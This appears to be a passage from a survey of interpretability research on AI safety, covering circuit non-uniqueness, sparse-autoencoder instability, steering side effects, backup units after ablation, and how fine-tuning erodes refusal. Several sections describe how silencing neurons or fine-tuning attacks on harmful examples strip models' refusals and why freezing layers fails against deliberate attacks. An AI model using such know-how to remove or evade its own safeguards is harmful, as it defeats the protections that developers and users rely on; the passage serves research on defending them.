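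Multiplying the number of circuits by the number of interpretations per circuit gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. This number overstates the variety, because adding a superfluous connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so explanations can differ in many ways that can't be tested with any input. But only minimal matches between algorithms and neurons were counted, and there were still 159.

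As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is far larger but also has far more to do, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger. In one larger test, a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

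Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would single out one explanation, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra neuron. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that involve different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and using either one causes no problem. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network.

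If repeated searches find different units, this matters more for deleting dangerous knowledge than for monitoring a model. Monitoring requires only one reliable signal, while deletion has to deal with every route by which the model can produce the knowledge.

### Different connections in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2 and a standard task in which the model has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. They treated the model as a graph of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. After finding one small set of connections that could do the task alone, they searched again with a penalty for reusing any of them.

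The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. As the researchers found more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and for each of those connections, they could find another good circuit without it. They conclude that GPT-2 has no unique mechanism for the task, and that several mechanisms coexist in its normal operation.

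The first conclusion is well supported if "mechanism" means a circuit that passes the usual tests. The second goes further than the evidence. A search that can keep or drop each of some 32,500 connections can choose from so many combinations that it may assemble a working route the intact model never uses. The success criterion was also lenient, because the right name only had to be more probable than one wrong name. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with shuffled weights would show how much of the result comes from the search itself.

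Another of their results is hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. When they switched off only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 93% of the second circuit was still running and the full second circuit performed perfectly by itself. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes when the first circuit is missing. The shared connections may well matter, since the circuits had about twice as many in common, despite the penalty, as the 46 or so expected from two random sets of these sizes.

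In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits with different connections do different things, which IoU does not measure. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, continue a repeated sequence of random words, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should answer D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran the search three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

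Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search, since even two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped only modestly (0.39 in the largest model). Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less in every model, so by structure alone the models seemed to have specialised circuits for rare and common words.

The researchers then tested what the differences did by starting from the connections that appeared in all five conditions and adding those that appeared in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly in their own condition. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 in their own condition and by 0.733 in the others, so 97% of the benefit was shared across conditions. In the smallest model, 81% was shared. Swapping the internal activations between rare and common words also made almost no difference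 in the four larger models.

Their study suggests that when combining repeated searches, it is better to keep the connections that most of them find than only those that all of them find. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Those common to at least three closed 99% or more of the gap in the four larger models. When several connections can substitute for one another, each search keeps some and drops others, so a strict intersection discards parts that the circuit needs. The ten-set IoU likewise counts a unit as shared only if all ten searches selected it. With Li and colleagues' data, one could count how many of the ten searches selected each unit, then test whether the units that most searches selected meet the criteria of reliability and locality.

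A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect separate parts when they exist. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised table, with a cue indicating which to use. The tests detected the separation in the six models where other checks had confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, mostly repeated the main finding, although one of the five models showed a small advantage for circuits tested on their own band.

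The study finds no reliable evidence that rare and common words go through different computations. It leaves open whether the model contains several redundant routes or the search picks different parts of one, so despite its title, it doesn't prove that each model has only one mechanism. The result also may not carry over to safety. Copying a rare word and copying a common one are the same task, so there is little reason to expect a model to learn them separately, but declining to reveal an address and declining to write a slur may be different tasks. The method still applies to safety, and before concluding that two datasets reveal two safety mechanisms, or that they reveal none, researchers should test whether the units found with one dataset have the same effect on requests from the other.

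### Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

Searches for learned features have the same problem even before the search begins, because each training run can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest values were less consistent across seeds than an older type that penalizes total activity, even at the same sparsity.

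In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a middle layer of GPT-2. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, features reappeared in 75% of the other runs, but most were present in either nearly every run or almost none.

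The gap between 30% and 75% probably reflects differences in the model and the number of features. The matching method seems to matter less, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they allowed each feature only one partner. But their threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is generous. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is the rotation between Network A and Network B. If one run learned a direction for each of two factors and another run learned their sum and difference, both of the first run's features would count as having reappeared.

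Switching off stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones, even though the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatically written descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

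Few of the unstable features reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one covered by stable features. Different runs seem to find the same region where something is encoded, but divide it along different axes. In a simulation with known factors confined to a low-dimensional region, the autoencoders also recovered the region but not the factors.

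If a safety-relevant concept lies in such a region, a monitor that reads one feature may depend on chance in training, but a probe that reads the whole region need not. Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and note that combining runs takes more computing time. Combining runs may also discard something useful, since the further training moved some of the pooled features towards less stable directions, apparently because those directions improved reconstruction.

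## Intervention tests of whether one concept can be changed alone

A unit that tracks only one concept can still affect several. What it tracks depends on the weights leading into it, and what it affects depends on the weights leading out. Suppose, as in Network A, that unit *a* is 1 for requests about a social group and unit *b* is 1 for requests that seek personal data. Later layers use the two units to compute the log-odds of each property. (If a property has probability *p*, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).) Apart from constants, the results are

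social-group log-odds = 2*a*

personal-data log-odds = 2*b* + *a*.

Each unit follows one factor exactly, so scores based on correlation would be perfect. But raising *a* by 1 also adds 1 to the personal-data log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To detect this side effect, we have to change the unit and measure both properties.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, looked for such side effects in language models. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

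The researchers recorded activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them, including the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of texts. They compared these with supervised linear probes and public autoencoders trained on ordinary text. They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data from 0 to 1 by repeating some sentences more often than others.

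The probes tracked the concepts much better than any autoencoder until the correlation reached about 0.9. Most methods got worse once the correlation passed 0.5, but the sparse shift autoencoder stayed steady throughout, as its theory predicts.

Most features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly from all the features together. But each concept was spread over many features, and probes typically improved little after using about ten of them. The features were therefore modular but not compact, which suggests that changing one should affect part of one concept and leave the other concepts unchanged.

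### Independence, selectivity and disjointness

To test that prediction, Mueller and colleagues steered one feature at a time, setting it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes on the model's final layer to see how the probability of every concept changed. A "concept" here is a single value, such as past tense. Let *E*(*j*, *i*) be the absolute change in ln *p*(concept *i*) after steering the feature chosen for concept *j*. The first two measures are

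independence of concept *i* = *E*(*i*, *i*) / Σⱼ *E*(*j*, *i*)

selectivity of feature *i* = *E*(*i*, *i*) / Σⱼ *E*(*i*, *j*).

Both sums leave out concept *i* and the other values of the same property, because making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less negative. Independence is high if only a concept's own feature affects it. Selectivity is high if a feature affects only its own concept. Neither has an upper limit, and a value of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones combined.

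The third measure, disjointness, concerns pairs of features. Two features are disjoint if

change from steering both = change from steering *i* alone + change from steering *j* alone.

The researchers predicted the joint changes in log-odds from the separate ones, and used *R*² to measure how well the predictions matched the results.

The units *a* and *b* show how a pair can be disjoint without being selective:

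| Change | Social-group log-odds | Personal-data log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Raise *a* by 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Raise *b* by 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Raise both by 1 | +2 | +3 |

The last row is the sum of the first two, so *R*² is 1, but *a* still changes both properties. With log-odds in place of ln *p*, the selectivity of *a* is 2/1, or 2, while *b* has no side effects and is perfectly selective. The social-group property is perfectly independent because only *a* affects it, while the personal-data property has an independence of 2.

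Because the effects add, an engineer who has measured the side effects of disjoint features can still cancel them, but only for the concepts that were measured. For example, raising *a* by 1 and lowering *b* by ½ raises the social-group log-odds by 2 and leaves the personal-data log-odds unchanged.

The next table gives the mean scores for three kinds of autoencoder. "ReLU" is the older kind that penalises total activity, and "Top-K" keeps a fixed number of the largest values.

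| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M: independence, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.21, 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.29, 0.27 | 0.21, 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.36, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.22, 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42, 0.62 | 0.21, 0.25 |

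Steering raised the intended concept but usually changed many others too. There are 11 concept values, so a feature that affected them all equally would have a selectivity of 0.11 to 0.14. A selectivity of 0.25 is only about twice that, and implies that each unrelated value changed roughly half as much as the intended one. The most selective feature, however, scored 2.74, so some concepts can be steered almost alone.

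Raising the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 did not generally lower the scores, so correlated training sentences probably did not cause the side effects. The language models were never retrained, and they may have learned from ordinary text to use one concept as evidence for another.

The effects of steering two features were almost perfectly additive, with *R*² between 0.93 and 1.00. This result was nearly guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoder, because the researchers trained it on the final layer, where the probes also measure the concepts. A probe's log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations, so the effects of any two fixed changes to that layer add up. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which change a middle layer, because the nonlinear operations in later layers could have made the two changes interact.

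These scores come from the first version of the paper, which steered the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept. In a later revision, which steered the feature most correlated with each concept, mean independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, mean selectivity from 0.25 to 0.84, and *R*² from 0.98 to 1.00. Features chosen for a large effect on one concept apparently tend to have larger effects on others too, so choosing the most powerful unit may yield a less selective one.

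The design may also exaggerate the side effects. Five times a feature's highest value is far outside its normal range, and a change that large could disturb other concepts even if smaller ones would not. Steering one feature is also an odd way to control a concept spread over ten. Measuring effects in ln *p* can add to the exaggeration, because ln *p* can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit. Raising the intended concept from a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 counts as 0.68, while lowering an unrelated one from 0.5 to 0.1 counts as 1.61, although the first is the larger change in log-odds.

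Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are much less varied than ordinary text and that they studied only four concepts, all categorical. The models are also small, and none of the concepts is a safety behaviour. The study therefore shows that good correlational scores don't guarantee selective control, but not how often control fails in a large model trained to refuse harmful requests.

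### Measuring several behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (2025) found similar side effects among safety behaviours. Suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic, and attempts to steer bias changed how often two of the models hallucinated. In one model, reducing implicit bias could make explicit bias worse. This intervention would have passed a test of a fairness unit that measured only implicit bias.

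*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) takes a more systematic approach, steering each behaviour in turn and measuring how all the others change to produce a table of cross-effects. The researchers first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour before the text degenerates. Their prompts also have to give each behaviour a chance to appear, since a model can't reveal an address when asked to add two numbers.

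The effect of changing a concept can depend on the prompt. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues imagine a model that predicts from a short biography whether someone has a six-figure salary. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender, but it answers yes more often for male accountants than for female ones. Changing the model's internal signal for gender would not affect its answers about lawyers, so someone who tested only lawyers' biographies would wrongly conclude that the model does not use gender. Averaging over all occupations would reveal an effect but understate it for accountants.

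Goyal and colleagues change a concept by replacing its value in one example with its value from another, which they call an interchange intervention. This makes extreme values easier to avoid than setting a feature to five times its maximum does. The resulting combination of concepts may still be unusual. For example, the data may contain few biographies of male midwives.

Side effects on behaviour don't always mean that two functions share a unit. For example, refusing less and agreeing more are similar by definition, so a change in one would often count as a change in the other even in a perfectly disentangled model.

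### Controls of the same size in the same place

Any large enough change to a network will damage something, so we also need to know what an equally large but meaningless change would do. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, made this comparison in image classifiers. They replaced a block's output *x* with its average *x̄*, which changes the network's running total by *x̄* − *x*. For the control, they shuffled the entries of *x̄* − *x* before adding it. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

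In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount, with a difference of at most about 0.04 points when averaged over blocks. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the test can detect a block whose content matters. MambaVision's difference is small partly because its accuracy depends little on any single block.

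Controls for safety units, such as the random weights used to check SPIN, often fail to match either size or place.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used better controls to search for safety neurons in ten models that accept both text and images. They replaced each candidate neuron's value with its average on safe requests and measured how much this reduced the model's probability of beginning a refusal. They did the same for 300 control neurons, drawn mostly from the layers with the most candidates, and kept only candidates whose effect clearly exceeded the usual effect of a control. They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model for harmful text. Silencing these neurons lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same sources.

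In the same study, removing the 50 directions in Qwen2.5-VL that best separated harmful from harmless images lowered refusals by 53 points. Removing 50 random directions as a control lowered them by 25 points, so almost half of the apparent effect required no information about harm.

A matched control does not ensure that a result holds on other data. Silencing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusals of harmful images by 40 points on held-out images from the collection used to find the neuron, but made no overall difference on a separate benchmark. The neuron probably responded to something common in the first collection, such as a visual style.

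### Effects on what the model writes

Probes inside a model are a convenient substitute for measuring its behaviour, but a change that a probe detects may not affect the output. Mueller and colleagues included a few examples of steered text. In one, steering Gemma's science feature turned a story beginning "Once upon a time" into one about a girl with a genetic disorder. A few examples can show that steering changes the output, but not how selective it is.

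Crude measures of outputs can also mislead. After silencing the safety neurons they had identified, Li, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals both by searching for stock phrases and by asking a language model to judge each reply. Depending on the model, judged refusals fell by 0.09 to 1.88 times as much as refusals counted by stock phrases. In the models with the lowest ratios, the neurons mainly controlled the wording of refusals.

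*Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that switching off 50 neurons removed a model's standard refusal, but the model still warned about harm and didn't help. The warnings continued when the researchers switched off 500. Among replies to prompts about suicide, 7 of 17 changed from unclear to a refusal. Calling the 50 neurons the model's safety neurons would be misleading, because it suggests that removing them makes the model comply with harmful requests.

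To test a claimed privacy unit, we should therefore check whether the model reveals the requested information and whether its replies about social groups change, and also ask the harmless questions suggested for SPIN.

### Units that take over after ablation

An ablation can also have too little effect because other units make up for the missing one. Suppose unit *p* copies a signal *s*, a second unit computes *b* = max(0, *s* − *p*), and the output is *p* + *b*. In the intact network *p* equals *s*, so *b* is always 0 and looks like a dead unit. If we switch off *p*, *b* rises to *s* and the output stays the same. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both units.

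Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant unit by its activation, gradient or individual ablation in the intact model. They therefore measure each unit twice:

growth = (effect of removing the unit after the main units are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model).

One test used the name task from the previous section, in which three attention heads help GPT-2 choose the right name. The right name led a competing one by 2.57 on the model's output scale, and removing the three heads lowered that lead by only 0.28. Eight known backup heads compensated for the loss. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

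Ranking heads by growth identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which caused similar damage. The AUC fell to 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of the original three heads, not to damage in general.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They argue that later units respond in proportion to the main unit's signal all along. If λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed, a later unit's contribution is

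*E*(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that unit. A unit with own = 0 and γ = −1 opposes the main unit in the intact model, contributing −1. Removing the main unit's signal raises this to 0, which looks like help but is only the end of opposition. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 after the removal. It would look like a dormant backup even though it has no switch.

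Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in steps to test whether its effect changed abruptly or linearly as four language models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at other strengths fairly well, with *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task also fitted the linear rule. Other smooth curves might fit as well, and the rule breaks down when the signal is pushed far beyond its normal range.

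Both kinds of response may occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time and found that backup heads contributed more while other heads stopped suppressing the same output.

Repeating a search after each ablation is a simple way to look for compensation. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched three times, silencing all the neurons found so far before each new round. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38–78% of the total. The later neurons may be backups, but each round tested only a limited number of the most promising candidates, so some may not have been tested in the first round. If the later neurons are backups, their effects should be larger after the first group is silenced than before.

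Compensation by other components can make a unit look more selective than it is. Suppose a unit supports both privacy and fairness, and only fairness has a backup. Switching off the unit would harm privacy and leave fairness unchanged, so the unit would appear to support only privacy. We would detect its role in fairness only if we also switched off the backup, or if a later change to the model disabled it.

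## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves entangled

Unlike ablation and steering, which change units a researcher has chosen, fine-tuning changes any weights that help reduce the loss on its training data. Some of those weights may also affect behaviour the data don't cover. If safety depended on separate units, engineers could preserve it by freezing those units and training the rest. Researchers disagree about whether this works, partly because they have frozen different units and trained on different data.

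### How training for one aim disturbs another

Suppose two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both affect how well a model handles fairness requests and privacy requests. Each purpose has its own loss, and the gradient of a loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases. Let the gradients be

fairness: (3, 1)

privacy: (−1, 2).

To reduce the privacy loss, training moves each weight against its privacy gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by −0.1 × (−1, 2), or (0.1, −0.2). For a small step, we can estimate the change in a loss by multiplying each weight's change by its gradient and adding the results:

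privacy loss: (−1)(0.1) + (2)(−0.2) = −0.5

fairness loss: (3)(0.1) + (1)(−0.2) = +0.1.

The model gets better at privacy and slightly worse at fairness. Fairness drops because the step raises *w*₁, which helps privacy a little and harms fairness a lot. The table compares this step with alternatives.

| Step | Change in (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Privacy loss | Fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights free | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.5 | +0.1 |
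| *w*₁ frozen | (0, −0.2) | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| *w*₂ frozen | (0.1, 0) | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Fairness direction removed | (0.07, −0.21) | −0.49 | 0 |

Freezing *w*₁ gives up a fifth of the privacy gain and improves fairness as well. With different numbers, though, freezing the weight that matters most for fairness can make fairness worse. If the privacy gradient were (2, −1), the unrestricted step would lower the fairness loss by 0.5, but the step with *w*₁ frozen would raise it by 0.1.

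The method in the last row subtracts from the privacy gradient the part that lies along the fairness gradient, so the step leaves the fairness loss unchanged without freezing anything. We can find a step like this unless the two gradients lie along the same line. We can therefore often train for one purpose without disturbing another, at least over small steps, even when every weight is used for both.

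### Better behaviour with the same shared units

Fine-tuning can improve Network B's behaviour without separating *z*₁ from *z*₂. The network's neurons hold *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. Suppose it computes its personal-data score with weights of 0.3 and −0.3, which gives 0.6*z*₂, and declines a request only if the score is above 0.75. It then fails to decline any request for personal data. Fine-tuning could change the weights to 0.5 and −0.5, which makes the score *z*₂, and the network would then decline all of these requests. The neurons still hold the same mixtures, and switching one off still damages both scores. *DeepSight*'s developers suspect that fine-tuning masks entanglement like this in released models.

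In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared small transformers before and after fine-tuning. The original models could count several letters in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. Some of the training strings contained exactly one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's only had to add one. Models that had rarely practised counting b's seem to have learned this shortcut, since they failed on strings without the pattern. After gentle fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues call such a thin addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

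They found something similar in models that write simple English stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. With the method that suppressed twists best, 12% of stories had a twist before retraining, 44–56% after 30 steps and 69–81% after 300. A model trained only on stories without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% and 44% at the same points. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The training loss supports the same conclusion, though, because it fell much faster in the models that had once been able to write twists.

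Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for units in GPT-2 Medium that survive fine-tuning. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. The team identified 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most closely towards toxic language, then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred text more probable relative to rejected text. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' vectors barely changed. The neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted their input. Making a few of them easier to activate raised the score again, to 0.458.

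Later work confirmed that such neurons survive but found that changes in their activations account for little of the drop in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four original models to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

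To reproduce most of DPO's effect, Yang and colleagues had to change every neuron that contributed less to the toxic direction after training. This produced between 85% and 121% of the fall in toxicity that DPO produced. They sort these neurons into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Together, the groups contain more than half of all the MLP neurons, so they are not a small unit that engineers could protect.

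Recent probe experiments also suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model uses information more than whether the model contains it. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, a probe still recognised harmful requests with an accuracy of 0.98, but a probe for the decision to refuse or comply failed.

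Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on six safety-trained models and applied them unchanged after fine-tuning the models on harmful examples. The fine-tuned models refused almost nothing, but the probes still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC between 0.750 and 0.995. Probes on three base models without safety training scored 0.907–0.944, which suggests that the surviving information comes largely from pretraining. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.834–0.846, so vocabulary alone could explain much of the probes' success.

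### Whether safety has its own subspace

Some defences assume that safety training changes a model's weights along a few directions that later training could avoid or preserve. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a defence that projects a fine-tuning update onto a "safety subspace" if the update differs too much from its projection. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether such subspaces are specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

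Researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its released, safety-trained version. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this difference from strongest to weakest. If the columns of *U* are the *k* strongest directions, the part of a later update Δ that lies in the subspace they span is *UU*ᵀΔ.

The researchers then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and tested the result. The share of an update inside the subspace was about the same for both kinds of training, and about the same as for random directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, we would expect harmful updates to be concentrated there.

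The strongest directions had larger effects than random ones. The table shows the results when the researchers kept half of the directions. Harmfulness is the average of a language model's ratings of the replies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths accuracy before, after full update | Strongest half, random half | Harmfulness before, after full update | Strongest half, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
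| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.53 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92, 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.64 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81, 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.76, 0.74 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66, 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.25, 0.23 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51, 3.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.26, 0.25 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61, 2.09 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify whatever the model is learning, good or bad. That is broadly right, but the strongest directions may matter somewhat more for harmful training. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest half produced 60% of the full gain in maths, compared with 50% for the random half. For harmfulness, the figures were 52% and 21%. This comparison is rough because the accuracies are rounded to two decimals.

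This tendency didn't make the subspace useful as a defence. When the researchers trained on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers and then removed the part of the update inside the subspace, harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions. Maths accuracy fell faster.

They also checked whether the two smaller Qwen models' harmfulness scores could be explained by a loss of general ability or by the models refusing everything. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 61–62% for one model and 64–65% for the other however much of the update they kept or removed, and refusals of harmless questions stayed at 3–4% and 5–6%, so neither explained the scores. The main results also held for single layers of one model and for a model they had made safer with DPO.

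Training some base models only on safe answers was meant to give a purer measure of safety, but it had little effect. In Llama-2-7B it lowered the harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released safety-trained version scored 1.74. A subspace derived from such a small improvement may contain little that is relevant to safety, which weakens the test.

Another test compared the updates directly. If the columns of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the main directions of two updates, with *k*₁ and *k*₂ directions each, their overlap is

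‖*Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂‖² / min(*k*₁, *k*₂),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. Ponkshe and colleagues expected harmful training to overlap most with the original safety training, since it has the opposite effect. In fact, the harmful and maths updates overlapped most with each other.

That result has other possible explanations. The harmful and maths updates started from the same model and used the same training settings, which could make them alike. Harmful training might also bypass safety units without reversing the changes that created them, as DPO reduced toxicity while leaving the toxic neurons' vectors in place. Its update could then overlap little with the update from the original safety training, even if safety occupied a separate region.

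The final test applied the same measure to activations. The main directions for maths prompts sometimes overlapped more with those for harmful prompts than the main directions for two sets of harmful prompts did with each other. But we can't tell from overlap whether two groups are separable. If harmless prompts produce activations near (1, 0) and harmful ones near (−1, 0), both groups have the same main direction, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the first coordinate still separates them.

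Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find a direction that controls refusal in a particular model, so their study is compatible with the successful probes described above. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace serves safety alone, but they tested only linear subspaces.

### The dispute over freezing

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) lists four studies that kept models safe by freezing critical parameters during fine-tuning, but adds that freezing them limits how well a model can adapt. One of the four, the SafeLayer study, froze a run of middle layers. Ponkshe and colleagues, however, cite two studies in which freezing selected parameters did not keep models safe. One is the study that applied SNIP and Wanda to safety, and *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) summarises its result in the same way.

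These studies froze different units. Two of them tested the frozen models with fine-tuning attacks, meaning further training that weakens a model's safeguards:

| Frozen units | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers (SafeLayer's developers) | Ordinary instructions, or examples that teach a hidden trigger | Refusals largely preserved |
| Single weights (SNIP and Wanda) | Fine-tuning attack | Little protection |
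| Parameters that affect safety in several languages | Fine-tuning attack | Little protection |

Lee, Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing layers also protects a model against harmful training data. They froze the layers published by SafeLayer's developers, then trained the models on harmful examples. After training on a hundred examples, all four models refused at most 19% of harmful requests, down from over 90%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model gave about as much protection. In six other models, they froze a longer run of layers, chosen separately for each model, and refusals fell to 3% or less.

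Freezing layers worked much better when only a few examples were harmful. It kept refusals near their original level in two models and partly preserved them in two more. When about 5% of the data for an ordinary task were harmful, a model with frozen layers still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned the task. Freezing could therefore help a company whose customers' data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but it can't stop someone who deliberately adds more.

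The two-weight example suggests why. Suppose the training objective is to increase the fairness loss. An unrestricted step changes the weights by 0.1 × (3, 1), or (0.3, 0.1), which raises the loss by 1.0. With *w*₁ frozen, the change is (0, 0.1) and the loss rises by only 0.1. Freezing the more important weight makes the damage ten times slower, but enough steps can still cause it. In ordinary training the damage is a side effect, so the objective doesn't reward completing it through the remaining weights.

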